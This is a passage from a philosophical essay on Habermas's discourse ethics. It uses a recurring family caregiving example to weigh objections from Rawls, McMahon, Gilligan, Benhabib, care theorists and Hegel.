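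Equal weight for everyone's interests does not clearly follow from an equal chance to contribute. The members of a family, including the children, might all sincerely believe that a parent's interests count for more than a child's. They could discuss the matter freely and agree on a rule that favours the father. Each of them would have had an equal chance to speak, but the reason that persuaded them would give their interests unequal weight. Habermas might suspect internal coercion, and in a family like Chloe's he would often be right. But he would need evidence of it beyond the children's belief. And if he defined coercion so that nobody free of it could hold such a belief, he would again be putting equality into the premises.

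### The reply to the charge of circularity

Habermas anticipated this accusation. He replies that the presuppositions of argument do not impose moral obligations. Arguers who presuppose that nobody is excluded are committed to open access to the discussion, but this does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone. Their equal rights to speak, their duty to be truthful and the ban on coercion apply to them as arguers, not to how they treat one another outside the discussion. A moral obligation arises only when they use (U) to select a proposed norm.

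This is a good answer to the charge that he has put morality in the premises, but the less moral content the presuppositions have, the less reason they give Dora to let Chloe's refusal decide the matter. Habermas claims only that (U) "can be rendered plausible" in this way, and he describes the argument as a sketch.

Habermas also admits that the sketch is incomplete. Traditional obligations do not extend beyond the family, tribe, city or nation, and he grants that the structure of communication alone cannot show people that they ought to adopt a morality of equal concern for all. The defence of (U) therefore needs further premises from his theory of modernisation, which holds that people in modern societies have learned to require reasons for inherited norms instead of accepting them without question.

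Finlayson finds a new circularity here. Habermas had wanted his moral theory to serve as evidence for his theory of modernisation, but it cannot provide independent support if it rests partly on that theory. In *Rebooting Discourse Ethics*, Heath (2014) adds that the later revisions undercut the basis of the original argument, which was an analysis of speech acts, because Habermas then separated his account of practical discourse from that analysis.

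### The charge of Eurocentrism

The American philosopher Amy Allen objects to the theory of modernisation itself. In a 2016 book, she argues that Habermas treats modernisation as a learning process, which commits him to a view of history as progress. Societies that have modernised then appear to have learned something that others have yet to learn, and his model is European societies. Enrique Dussel, an Argentine-born philosopher, had criticised Habermas along similar lines in 1993. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both charge that his theory ends by asserting "the developmental superiority of European modernity".

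Habermas had considered a version of this charge in 1996. He replied that people in all cultures argue, at least informally, and that no other practice can replace argument, so it would be hard to dispute that (D) is neutral between cultures.

The reply is plausible, but people everywhere may argue without presupposing the same things. The village elders, for example, argue without inviting everyone. Habermas also claims neutrality only for (D). He concedes that (U) may contain ethnocentric assumptions and relies on the four presuppositions to dispel that suspicion. That defence needs the theory of modernisation to complete it, so his answer to Allen depends on the theory she attacks.

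His defenders can reply better by pointing to the growing acceptance of human rights around the world, which Kettner cites against strong forms of cultural relativism. If people with very different traditions accept equal rights for their own reasons, the idea of equality is not just a European prejudice. But they may accept equal rights without regarding Europe as more advanced, and without accepting (U). A defender of (U) could therefore give up the claim about historical progress and offer (U) to people in different cultures as a proposal they may reject.

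### What is left without the derivation

If the derivation fails, Dora can reject (U) without contradicting herself. But she must still follow the rules of discourse while she argues, and the family can still use those rules to criticise an agreement that Chloe accepted out of fear.

Anyone who accepts Benhabib's two moral premises can still adopt (D). Even Ndayambaje, who rejects the derivation of (U), thinks that people who no longer share a metaphysical picture of the world cannot justify moral norms without discussion. (U) remains as a hypothesis about which norms deserve acceptance, and people can judge it by its results in cases like Chloe's. Finlayson describes this as a retreat from justifying morality to elucidating it, which means explaining the moral point of view to people who already take it.

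Martínez points out that Kant had to make a similar retreat. He first tried to derive morality from freedom, and later treated our awareness that the moral law binds us as a "fact of reason", something we already know and cannot derive from anything more basic. Martínez compares this with Habermas's appeal to modern people's commitment to settling their conflicts by deliberation. The comparison helps to show that Habermas is still a Kantian, but it does not make (U) any harder for Dora to reject. She is willing to deliberate with Chloe, but Chloe still has to give her a moral reason why one person's refusal should outweigh everyone else's gain.

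## Must the people affected take part themselves?

Suppose Chloe finds a moral reason that convinces Dora, and Dora now wants to judge rules by (U). She knows the family well, so she could work out alone what each rule would do to Ana, Ben, Chloe and their father, and ask herself whether each of them could accept it. Philosophers call a theory monological if one person can carry out its test alone, and dialogical if the test requires an actual conversation. Habermas wanted a dialogical theory and thought this was his main improvement on Kant.

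### Why Habermas wants a real conversation

In the 1983 essay Habermas argues that taking part themselves is the best way for people to prevent others from distorting their interests. Each person is therefore the final judge of her own interests. But he adds that she describes those interests in words learned from her culture, and that others may criticise those words.

In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, his side of a 1995 exchange with Rawls, Habermas returns to his objection to Kant and compares Kant's test with the Golden Rule. Someone who follows the Golden Rule asks how he would want to be treated. Under Kant's test, he asks what everyone could will, but he still answers from his own view of the world, which others may not share.

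Conversation can also change what people think they need. Suppose Ana says she needs Ben's money to pay for a carer. As they talk, she notices that the cost bothers her less than being the only one their father can telephone at night. Ben could take some of those calls from abroad. Dora might have accurately imagined Ana's position as Ana saw it before the conversation, and still have missed that the calls bothered her more.

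The dissertation *Making Moral Decisions* (2001) examines procedures from the utilitarian, Kantian and virtue traditions that a person can follow alone. It finds that they do not always lead to accurate moral thinking, and recommends discussion in small groups. This finding is a good reason to talk with others, but a procedure that sometimes goes wrong may still be acceptable when discussion is impossible.

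Habermas allows Dora to form a view on her own, but he says that the idea of an agreement reached in discourse requires more justification from someone judging alone than Kant's test would. She has to treat her conclusion as a guess about how an argument with the others would turn out.

### The exchange with Rawls

Rawls called the imagined choice behind the veil of ignorance the "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties to it are free and equal and jointly commit themselves to principles of justice. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for all. They would then require equal access to public offices, and allow social inequalities only if these also benefited the least privileged.

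One person could choose the principles of justice alone in Rawls's original position, so Habermas concluded in 1983 that Rawls was as monological as Kant. The Spanish philosopher Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, finds the criticism partly accurate but exaggerated in places.

In a 1995 exchange with Rawls in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Habermas called their disagreement a "family quarrel" and raised three doubts about the original position. The first is about the motives of the parties, who represent citizens with a sense of justice. Those citizens will sometimes honour a fair arrangement against their own interest, but the parties seek only the citizens' advantage. Habermas asks how the parties can understand an interest in justice that they do not share. Rawls could give them more moral understanding, but he had hoped to derive fair principles from self-interested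 choosers by placing fair limits on their choice. The more moral he makes the choosers, the less those limits contribute to the fairness of the principles.

Habermas also objects that such choosers have to treat rights as goods to be shared out, like income. He says that rights govern how people treat one another, and that people enjoy them only by exercising them.

His third doubt is about the veil of ignorance. Rawls has to hide everything that could bias the parties, but nothing that might turn out to matter to justice. He then lifts the veil in stages, as people frame a constitution, pass laws and apply them. If they learn something that casts doubt on the principles, the principles have already been chosen. To avoid such surprises, Rawls would have to foresee much of what he keeps from the parties. People who argue without a veil can raise new information as it comes up.

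Rawls replied in the same issue that Habermas had mistaken who does the judging. The parties are characters in a thought experiment. "You and I", and over time all citizens, judge whether the experiment represents fairness well and whether its principles fit our considered judgements. If they do not fit, we can revise the principles, the experiment or the judgements until they do, a result Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In its fullest form, each citizen has taken account of every other citizen's arguments, and a philosopher has no more authority than anybody else. Rawls also denied that Habermas's procedure was free of moral content, because Habermas builds values such as equality and openness into it.

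This seems to me a successful answer to the charge that Rawls leaves justice to a solitary expert.

Rawls's citizens do talk to one another, but about the thought experiment, whereas Habermas has them discuss the norm itself. Habermas's worry about information is harder to dismiss, because someone like Chloe can object only after the parties have chosen without her. But Rawls was choosing principles for a society's main institutions, so he never proposed to settle a quarrel like hers behind the veil of ignorance.

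Habermas also asked whether Rawls had confused justifying a conception of justice with getting people to accept it. Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same political conception. Habermas wondered whether this would help show that the conception was right or only that it would be stable. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Finlayson's book on the debate defends Rawls on the grounds that if citizens who disagree about much else accept the conception for reasons they share, those reasons still justify it.

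### One joint judgement or several separate ones?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Christopher McMahon distinguished in 2000 between two meanings of the demand for dialogue. In weak dialogue, the siblings and their father each judge independently whether Rule 2 would satisfy everyone's interests, and they reach the same conclusion. In strong dialogue, they make a single judgement together. McMahon attributes the strong version to Habermas and Rehg, and argues that it is incoherent.

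His first argument is that in strong dialogue Ana, like everyone else, has to suspend judgement until all the others have answered. She also has no reason to work out from her own perspective whether Rule 2 is valid, because until everyone has answered there is nothing for her to be right about. A juror can judge for herself, because the accused either took the money or did not, whatever the jury decides. If his guilt consisted in the verdict, she would have nothing to base her judgement on.

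McMahon's second argument is that if a norm is valid only while everyone jointly accepts it, nobody can ever break a valid norm. Rule 2 would stop being valid as soon as Ben stopped paying, and nobody could tell him that he had done wrong.

Habermas has a good reply to the second argument. Ben may stop paying because he wants a new car, while still believing that he ought to pay. He would then have broken the rule without withdrawing his agreement. Even if he does withdraw it, he may be doing so for a bad reason, and (U) concerns what people could accept in a free argument.

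But this reply strengthens the first argument. If Ben can be mistaken in refusing, the reasons for and against the rule must have weight independently of his answer, and each person can assess them without waiting for the others, as weak dialogue holds. Weak dialogue still allows the four to talk at length before they judge, so Habermas could adopt it and still want a conversation. He would have to give up the idea that their agreement itself helps to make the norm valid, but he could keep the more modest claim that talking changes what people want, as it did with Ana and the night calls, and so can change which rule they have reason to accept.

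### Speaking for those who cannot

Some of those affected by a norm cannot take part in the discussion. Ben's one-year-old daughter will one day live under whatever rule people adopt about elderly parents, and so will people not yet born. The rule also affects a man with a cognitive disability so severe that he will never follow an argument about who should look after him. A rule about keeping hens in cages affects the hens, though people disagree about whether animals belong among "all affected".

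Habermas allows participants to hold what he calls advocatory discourses, in which they imagine themselves in other people's positions and argue on their behalf. He has little choice, since nobody could assemble everyone a general norm affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is a large concession, because the actual conversation might be between just two people, while those affected include every being that matters morally. If Ana and Ben may speak for all of them, it is hard to see why Dora should not be allowed to speak for Ana and Ben also.

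Advocates also face different tasks. When Ben speaks for his daughter, he can ask what she would accept as an adult, and in twenty years she can tell him if he got it wrong. People born later will be able to complain too, though perhaps too late to prevent the harm. The disabled man will never be able to correct his advocate. If she asks what he would say if he could argue, she is imagining someone with different abilities and probably different needs. She would do better to look at what comforts or distresses him. But then she is judging what is good for him, and (D), which refers to the agreement of participants, does not tell her how to do that. Advocates for animals face the same difficulty, and it is worse for them because they know less about what the animals' lives are like.

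### Mistakes that a lone reasoner cannot notice

The best reply to Dora is that she can correct only the mistakes she suspects. When she imagines Chloe's objections, she misses any that she hasn't thought of herself.

A person who imagines being in someone else's place can still miss a wrong done to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) how a group of women at Cornell University met in 1975 and compared their experiences of unwanted sexual advances at work. They found that many of them had put up with the same treatment, and they named it "sexual harassment". Before then, a conscientious employer could have put himself in his secretary's place and concluded that she merely had an annoying colleague. He could not have found his mistake by imagining harder, because the women themselves only began to understand what was happening to them when they talked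 to one another.

Dora could read letters and memoirs, or interview the family one by one, which would help because it would let other people correct her. She would do better still to show Chloe what she has concluded and ask what she has misunderstood. The difference between judging alone and judging in dialogue is a matter of degree, and Dora moves towards dialogue as she gives people more chances to respond.

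This also explains why she may speak for an infant without being entitled to speak for everybody. A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient where it hurts, but he should ask a patient who is awake. Even for those who cannot speak, several advocates are usually better than one. Rule 1 would give Ben a claim on his daughter's support when he is old. If he argues on her behalf that the rule is fair, Chloe can point out that he stands to gain from it, but nobody can do the same for Dora while she is alone at her kitchen table.

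But conversations also produce mistakes. If fear keeps Chloe silent, Dora may reach a better answer alone than the family reaches together. The reply therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Habermas wanted. People who can speak for themselves should normally do so, because a judgement made without them is more likely to be wrong, but a norm can be valid even if they never met to discuss it.

### "Would agree" and "did agree"

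(D) tests whether a norm *could* meet with everyone's agreement. Chloe's relatives could wear her down until she agreed to almost anything, so "could" has to mean what she would accept in a free and well-informed argument. This hypothetical agreement can differ from the agreement people actually give. If Chloe signs a paper endorsing Rule 1 because she is afraid of her father, she has agreed to a rule she would not have accepted in a fair discussion. She might also never be asked about an improved Rule 2 that she would gladly accept. On Habermas's 1996 wording of (U), Rule 1 is invalid despite her signature, and the improved Rule 2 may be valid even though she never agreed to it.

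Actual agreement is still useful evidence of what people would accept, and the more closely they followed the rules of discourse, the better that evidence is.

Taking part can also matter for reasons other than evidence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so someone who would have agreed to it is not bound as she would be by a promise. A doctor may be certain that his patient would consent to an operation, but if she is awake he must still ask her, because the decision is hers. Habermas makes a similar point when he says that nobody can substitute for another person's "yes" or "no", and that people should be able to see themselves as having made the norms they live under. Even if Dora could predict every answer Chloe would give, Chloe would not have taken part in the decision.

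People do not have to consent to every norm that binds them. Chloe's father cannot excuse the abuse by saying that nobody asked him whether he accepted a rule against it. Actual agreement matters more when people have to choose among several acceptable arrangements, or when someone wants to act in their name. If it would be fair for the siblings to divide the cost of a carer either equally or by income, Dora cannot impose one of these arrangements on the grounds that they would have chosen it. Similarly, a hundred citizens chosen by lot cannot consent on behalf of millions of others, although their agreement may be good evidence of what the others would have said.

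## What does the ethics of care say that the procedure leaves out?

Dora and the siblings have been looking for rules that everyone affected could accept. Some critics think people who look only for such rules overlook much of what the siblings owe their father and one another. This objection began in psychology, in a dispute over how moral reasoning matures.

### Kohlberg's stages and the Heinz dilemma

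The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) gave people invented dilemmas and scored the reasons they offered. In the best-known one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist will neither lower it nor let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages at three levels, and the last column of the table gives an invented example of each kind.

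| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason for stealing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | It avoids punishment | Heinz will be in trouble if he lets her die |
| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own needs, or repays a favour | He needs his wife |
| Conventional | 3 | People close to one would think well of it | A good husband would do it |
| Conventional | 4 | It upholds the law and one's duties | He took on this duty when he married |
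| Postconventional | 5 | It respects basic rights and agreed standards | Property laws exist to protect people's lives |
| Postconventional | 6 | It follows universal principles one has chosen | Anyone's life matters more than anyone's property |

Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere go through the stages in this order, although few adults reach the last two. Meehan (1995), in *Feminists Read Habermas*, explains that Habermas used this work against relativism. Cultures face different moral problems, but if reasoning matures in the same way in all of them, its highest form is not just a local custom.

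Kohlberg's evidence was weakest for Stage 6, the stage for which Habermas most needed it. According to a 1984 review by the psychologist Lawrence Walker, reprinted in Larrabee's *An Ethic of Care* (1993), Kohlberg's team found no Stage 6 reasoning in the all-male group they followed over many years, and kept the stage only as a theoretical construct.

Carol Gilligan, who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, challenged his scale in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Larrabee recounts that she had planned to interview students facing the Vietnam draft, but President Nixon ended it. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, she interviewed twenty-nine women who were considering having an abortion. Gilligan heard them describe a conflict between responsibilities to different people, including themselves, more than a conflict between rights.

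She also compared the answers that two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, gave to the Heinz dilemma. Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug. He said that a life is worth more than money, and that the druggist can make more money later but nobody can replace Heinz's wife. He called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy thought that Heinz should not steal the drug, but that his wife should not die either. She pointed out that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again and have nobody to get her more of the drug. She suggested that he could try to borrow the money, or that he and the druggist could talk until they found another way. The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy became less sure of herself.

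Amy scored about a stage lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy had answered a different question. Jake asked which of two claims was stronger. Amy assumed that somebody had to help the sick woman and asked how the people around her could do so without harming one another. Gilligan called Jake's approach justice reasoning and Amy's care reasoning. MoralEdK12, an educational website, expresses the two approaches as instructions not to treat others unfairly and not to turn away from someone in need.

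Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk, and she expected the druggist to give way once he understood that the woman would die. Her preference for talking might suggest that Habermas would side with her, but she was not proposing that the two men test a norm about theft.

### Do women and men reason differently?

Walker's review gives little support to the idea that women do worse on Kohlberg's scale, although many readers took Gilligan to have discovered a women's morality. In 31 studies of children and younger adolescents, with 2,879 participants, researchers reported a significant sex difference in only 6 of 41 samples. One of the six turned out not to be significant, and the other five favoured girls. In 35 studies of older adolescents and students, they reported differences in 10 of 46 samples, sometimes favouring men and sometimes women. Tronto (1987), in *Beyond Gender Difference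 to a Theory of Care*, adds that where women did score lower, they had had fewer opportunities to take on different social roles.

Gilligan could accept all this, because Kohlberg's test measures how well people reason about justice, and she had claimed that women more often think about care. Jaffee and Hyde's *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) combined the studies of that question and found that women used care reasoning more (*d* = 0.28) and men used justice reasoning more (*d* = 0.19). The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two sexes' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 means that about 61 per cent of women score above the average man, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

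The gap is real but small. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combined 19 studies of the related ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, and also found a small advantage for women, of 0.25. Sex differences of this size are common. Hyde's 2005 review of 46 meta-analyses on all kinds of traits found that 48 per cent of the differences lay between 0.11 and 0.35 and another 30 per cent were smaller, according to W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*.

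Tronto suspects that social position explains more than sex does. People who depend on the goodwill of the powerful have reason to pay close attention to others and to hesitate before judging them. She cites interviews in which Black Americans and Chicano, Eskimo and Indian children voiced similar moral concerns, though she calls this evidence circumstantial. She also warns that in a society that treats men as the norm, feminists who defend care as women's morality may reinforce the view that it is inferior. They may also neglect to ask whether it is a good moral theory. Fundació Grífols' *The ethic of care* reports that Gilligan herself came to insist that everyone has obligations of care.

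None of this settles whether Amy noticed something that Jake missed. Even if boys and girls gave her answer equally often, Habermas would still have to say where her concern for the sick woman belongs in his theory.

### The generalised and the concrete other

The philosopher Seyla Benhabib turned Gilligan's findings into a philosophical argument. *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* (Benhabib, 1985) contrasts two ways of regarding another person. The first is to see Chloe as a generalised other, who has the same rights as everybody else, her own sense of justice and her own idea of a good life. The second is to see her as a concrete other, with a particular history and character, and with needs that the next person may not have.

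Benhabib directs her argument mainly at Kohlberg and Rawls. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A fair judge treats like cases alike, and would accept her own judgement if she changed places with the person she is judging.
2. To tell whether two cases are alike, or to change places with someone in imagination, she has to know who that person is and how he sees the situation.
3. If she regards him only as a generalised other, she ignores everything that distinguishes him from herself.
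4. She then has nobody to change places with except a second copy of herself.
5. So she must also regard him as a concrete other, and she needs to hear from him what that involves.

The second step is the most persuasive. Suppose Ana complains that Ben never calls their father. She thinks he is ungenerous, and he thinks he has a right to his evenings. Abbott (2023), in *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*, quotes Benhabib's observation that people often disagree because one sees a lack of generosity where the other sees a legitimate right. Ana cannot tell whether Ben's case is like her own until she knows what he does with those evenings and what happened the last time he called.

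Benhabib also objects to how modern philosophers divided up moral life. They pictured the moral person as an independent adult, in practice the male head of a household, who needs rules for dealing with other independent adults. They treated what went on at home, including raising his children and nursing his parents, as a matter of natural feeling or private choice. Benhabib replies that everyone begins life as a child who survives only by depending on others. Confining morality to justice makes this care a private matter and leaves the women who provide it without the moral vocabulary to ask who ought to be doing it.

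Benhabib does not want to replace justice with care, because people who care for their own can be brutal to everyone else, as in her example of the Mafia. She therefore holds that people may act on their attachments only within the limits set by universal respect. Abbott reports the criticism that the generalised other then still takes priority, since Benhabib allows concern for particular people only on terms that apply to all. That is true, but it is hard to see how she could avoid it without giving up her objection to the Mafia.

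Nancy Fraser accepted Benhabib's contrast but thought it drew too much on intimate life. In *Toward a Discourse Ethic of Solidarity*, Fraser (1986) argues that love and friendship are poor guides to how strangers should treat one another in politics. She proposes regarding others as members of groups with their own histories and ways of describing their needs, a standpoint she calls the "collective concrete other". This suits a social movement better than a family. If Ben regards his sister Chloe as a member of the group of abuse survivors, he will understand some of what she says but may still overlook their relationship as siblings.

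### Habermas's answers

Habermas had replied to Gilligan in 1983, before Benhabib's essay appeared. He thought Gilligan had failed to distinguish several problems people face once they stop taking their community's norms for granted. They have to work out how a general norm applies in a complicated case, find the motivation to act on it, and decide how to live. In his view, none of these problems affects which norms are valid. He therefore held that much of what Gilligan's subjects talked about concerned the application of norms or the good life.

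Benhabib tests this answer in an essay in Meehan's collection. Suppose parents can afford to educate only one of their children, and must choose between an expensive college for an untalented son and medical school for his gifted sister. Habermas would call that a moral question, because the children's interests conflict. But if the son decides to study business instead of joining his father's firm, Habermas would say he is only choosing a way of life. Benhabib finds this "profoundly counterintuitive". She says the moral questions that most trouble people are about family, love and friendship, and that these questions are also personal.

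She traces the mistake to confusing how people must justify moral judgements with what those judgements may be about. A universalist holds that anyone who makes a moral claim must give reasons that respect everybody equally, but this does not mean that moral claims can concern only rights and the division of goods. The siblings' argument about Rule 2 supports her, since it was entirely about care and they could still test the rule by (U).

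Habermas could agree with much of this. "Parents must not neglect their children" is a norm about care that everyone could accept, so it counts as moral in his sense. The dispute is about the rest of care, such as whether Ana is patient with her father or merely gets him washed and fed. More than the word "moral" is at stake, because if Ana's patience is a matter of the good life rather than of morality, it has to give way whenever it conflicts with what everyone could agree to.

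Habermas gave a different answer in *Justice and Solidarity* (1986), an essay on Kohlberg's sixth stage. By then Kohlberg had tried to make room for Gilligan's ideas by adding benevolence to justice. Habermas thought the two needed a common basis, which he found in how people become individuals. A child acquires a sense of who she is only through relationships, so she remains vulnerable to damage in them. A morality that protects her must therefore protect both her freedom and the relationships that sustain her. He called the first task justice and the second solidarity, and described them as two sides of the same thing.

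This is a good reply to critics who say that Habermas imagines people as self-sufficient, but it helps Ana less. Solidarity in this sense is concern for the welfare of everyone who shares a form of life, and members owe it to one another equally. Ana wants to know what she owes one difficult old man who can give her very little in return. Habermas later withdrew the claim, saying in a 2013 lecture on the European crisis that it had turned solidarity into a moral idea and taken the politics out of it.

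### Is the concrete other already part of the procedure?

Habermas's defenders think Benhabib misdescribes his theory. Her complaint that a judge knows too little about others may be fair to Rawls, but ideal role taking already requires participants to learn about one another. Wright (2004), in *Particularity and Perspective Taking*, argues that Habermas's theory, properly understood, meets many of the conditions that feminist philosophers set for an adequate moral theory. He compares ideal role taking with what the philosopher María Lugones called "world"-travelling. Lugones wrote that she could not love her mother well until she learned to see things, including herself, as they looked from her mother's world.

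Finlayson (2013), in *Women and the standpoint of concrete others*, goes further and calls Benhabib's distinction misconceived. He accepts some of her criticisms of Habermas, but doubts that they have much to do with feminism or help end women's oppression. A separate reason to distrust the distinction is that it combines a point about how much a judge should know with a point about what kind of reason should move her. A judge might know everything about Chloe and still ask whether Chloe's reason would hold for anyone with a similar history.

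This defence succeeds against the five-step argument, but it also shows what care theorists find missing in Habermas. The siblings listen to Chloe's story to find out whether a rule is acceptable, and once they have found a reason that anyone in her position could give, they no longer need the details. Someone who cares about Chloe needs the details for another purpose. Ana might learn from the same story that her sister cannot bear being in a room with the door shut, and leave it open next time. Ana's response is morally good even though no norm is in dispute.

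The American philosopher Iris Marion Young raised an objection that applies to Benhabib as much as to Habermas. She thought that people cannot change places in imagination, and that it is dangerous to believe they can. Her example comes from Oregon, where officials planning to ration health care around 1990 drew on a telephone survey. Many healthy respondents, asked to imagine using a wheelchair, said they would rather be dead, though most people who use wheelchairs do not feel that way. The respondents had projected their own fears onto wheelchair users. Young recommended asking people questions and accepting that some of their answers will remain foreign. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency*, an essay on Benhabib and Young, concludes that people need a sense of both what they share with another person and how she differs from them.

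Habermas can accept the advice, since he also wants people to ask. But he relies on advocates when those affected cannot speak, and Young's example suggests that these advocates may describe themselves instead of those they speak for, with nobody there to correct them.

### The dispute over the right and the good

Benhabib's complaint about private matters is one of several objections to Habermas's division between moral and ethical questions.

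The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asks why anyone should follow the procedure. Someone who thinks it important to settle norms by free argument must already value something, such as the dignity of people who can govern themselves. Taylor concludes that Habermas's account of what is right rests on an unacknowledged account of what is good. This objection is harder to answer because the attempt to derive (U) from the rules of argument failed, so Habermas can no longer say that people who argue are committed to (U) whatever they value.

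Hilary Putnam starts from the words people use to state norms. Chloe might say that it is cruel to make her support her father. "Cruel" both describes an act and condemns it, and people learn to use the word well by acquiring a certain view of how human beings can suffer. If such views belong to the ethical side of Habermas's division, where he expects no universal agreement, then a norm against cruelty cannot be universal either. Putnam concludes that Habermas must either grant that value judgements can be objectively right or give up much of what he says about norms.

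McCarthy, whose formula Habermas had borrowed, doubts that participants could agree on what is equally good for all when they understand their needs differently. Some families think a nursing home gives an old man safety and company, while others think it means his children have abandoned him. Both views concern his interest in being looked after, and neither rests on a factual mistake. McCarthy thinks that if such differences persist after a fair discussion, people will have to live with reasonable disagreement, and sometimes with a compromise, on questions that Habermas expected to have one right answer.

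Rainer Forst, a German philosopher who studied under Habermas, defends the division between moral and ethical questions, but he draws it by what people demand of each other rather than by topic. A question becomes moral when someone demands that others act in a certain way, because she then owes them reasons that none of them could reasonably reject. She may not claim a right that she denies to them or assume that they share her ideals. Ana can look after her father because her religion tells her to, and nobody else has to find that reason convincing. But if she tells Chloe to do the same, she owes Chloe a reason that doesn't assume Chloe shares her religion.

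Forst's version answers Benhabib's worry about the private sphere better than Habermas's own does. Housework and the care of parents become moral questions as soon as somebody in the family demands help or a justification for not getting it. Forst's version also explains why moving to a nursing home can be an ethical question for a father choosing for himself and a moral one for children who want to send him there. But the participants still have to decide which rejections are reasonable, and for that they need words like "cruel" and "abandoned". Forst explains well when people owe one another reasons that all of them could accept, but he has not shown that they can always find such reasons without first agreeing on some values.

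### People who depend on one another

Care theorists also question whether morality is something that equals work out between them. In *Caring* (1984), the American philosopher Nel Noddings argues that the basic moral relation is between someone who cares and someone who receives care. The carer gives the other person her full attention and for a time puts his purposes ahead of her own. He need not do the same for her, but he contributes by responding, as a baby does when it stops crying. Noddings distrusts universal principles because people can use them to avoid attending to the person in front of them.

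Virginia Held argues that philosophers who model society on a contract between independent adults start from an unusual case. A mother and her small child did not choose each other, are not equal in power, and cannot simply leave. Held suggests asking how relations between citizens would look if theorists started from that relationship. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto focuses more on who does the work of care. She points out that people with money or status can pass this work on to others and then hardly notice that it happens, which she calls "privileged irresponsibility". Ben shows a mild form of this, since he has never had to change his father's sheets.

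Dependence can spoil a discussion even when everybody keeps to the rules. The siblings' father needs Ana to wash him and bring his food. He may dislike how she does it but say nothing, because he is afraid she will come less often. Ana has not threatened him, and would be upset to learn that he was afraid. Habermas can call this fear internal coercion and say that the father's silence is not agreement. But a person who makes a coercive threat can withdraw it, whereas Ana cannot remove her father's need for help. Ana is also at a disadvantage, because if somebody has to stay with him while the family meets to discuss the rule, it will probably be her.

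Fraser adds that the moral vocabulary people inherit suits independent individuals who make exchanges with one another, and has few words for lasting dependence. She still counts it in favour of discourse ethics that participants may challenge this vocabulary. For example, Ana can object when Ben calls what she does "free time".

Habermas has a strong reply to the general charge. People can argue as equals about relations that are not equal. Adults who discuss how to treat infants need not pretend that infants match them in strength or understanding, and they may well agree on a norm that requires much more of adults than of infants. They can also agree that nobody should have to bear the whole burden of another person's care, which would give Ana a claim on Ben and perhaps on the state. A care theorist who wants to protect carers from exploitation needs norms of this kind. Noddings distrusts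 principles, so she has less to offer Ana here than Habermas does.

The reply works only if people who are good at arguing also listen to those who are not. Simone Chambers, in an essay in Meehan's collection, describes a group that tried to ensure this. In 1983, women opposed to nuclear weapons set up a peace camp at the Seneca Army Depot in New York State and agreed to make decisions by consensus. Their handbook forbade members to interrupt or coerce one another, and also told them to speak up, look for common ground, and block a decision only on principle. When they debated whether to admit men, a woman who wanted her partner's company had to explain why admitting men would be good for everyone.

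Chambers points out that Habermas mostly states the conditions of discourse as freedoms that others must not interfere with. Everyone could respect those freedoms while the shyest members never spoke. The women at Seneca had drawn on what they regarded as female values, such as nurturing others and sensitivity to feelings, and Chambers thinks an ethic of care describes the attitudes needed for good discussion better than an ethic of justice does. Her evidence comes from one camp of committed activists, and she doubts larger and more varied groups could make decisions this way. But her point about silence applies even in a family of four, where someone has to notice that the father has stopped complaining and ask him why.

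Noticing is also the part of care that the procedure is least able to replace. A discourse begins when somebody disputes a claim, and a person in need may not have made any claim. If Ana sees that her father has left his dinner for the third evening running, she has to work out whether he is ill, sad or ashamed of his shaking hands before she can apply any rule about supporting parents. Rule 2 obliges her to help him, but it doesn't settle whether she should call a doctor or cut up his meat.

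## How do norms valid for everyone fit particular situations?

Ana's uncertainty about her father's uneaten dinners illustrates an old complaint about moral principles, which G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) raised against Kant. Hegel thought that a principle general enough to bind everybody leaves each person without guidance, and that people learn what to do from the families, occupations and states they belong to.

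### Hegel's complaint

In his 1988 essay on Hegel, Habermas picks out four of Hegel's objections to Kant, two of which concern particular situations. Hegel thought that Kant's test was empty, because a person who sets aside the content of a duty has nothing left to judge. He also thought that any rule the test produced would be insensitive to particular cases. His other objections were that a bare "ought" cannot move people to act, and that people convinced of their own pure principles may excuse crimes committed for higher ends.

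Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, suggests that neither Kantians nor Hegelians can decisively win the dispute over the first objection. One version of the objection, Hegel's claim that any maxim could pass Kant's test, is easy to answer because, as Finlayson points out in *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?*, "I will break promises when convenient" fails it.

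Finlayson thinks Hegel had a better argument about one of Kant's examples. A man holds money that somebody left with him, and there is no record of the deposit. Kant reasoned that he may not keep it, because if everyone in his position did so, nobody would make deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits, or even without property, is not contradictory, so the man's maxim conflicts only with an institution that Kant took for granted.

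Habermas has a better answer to Hegel here than Kant does, because Habermas tests norms by agreement and not just consistency. The depositor can explain what losing his savings would do to him, and a poor man can ask why anyone should own so much, which opens property itself to discussion.

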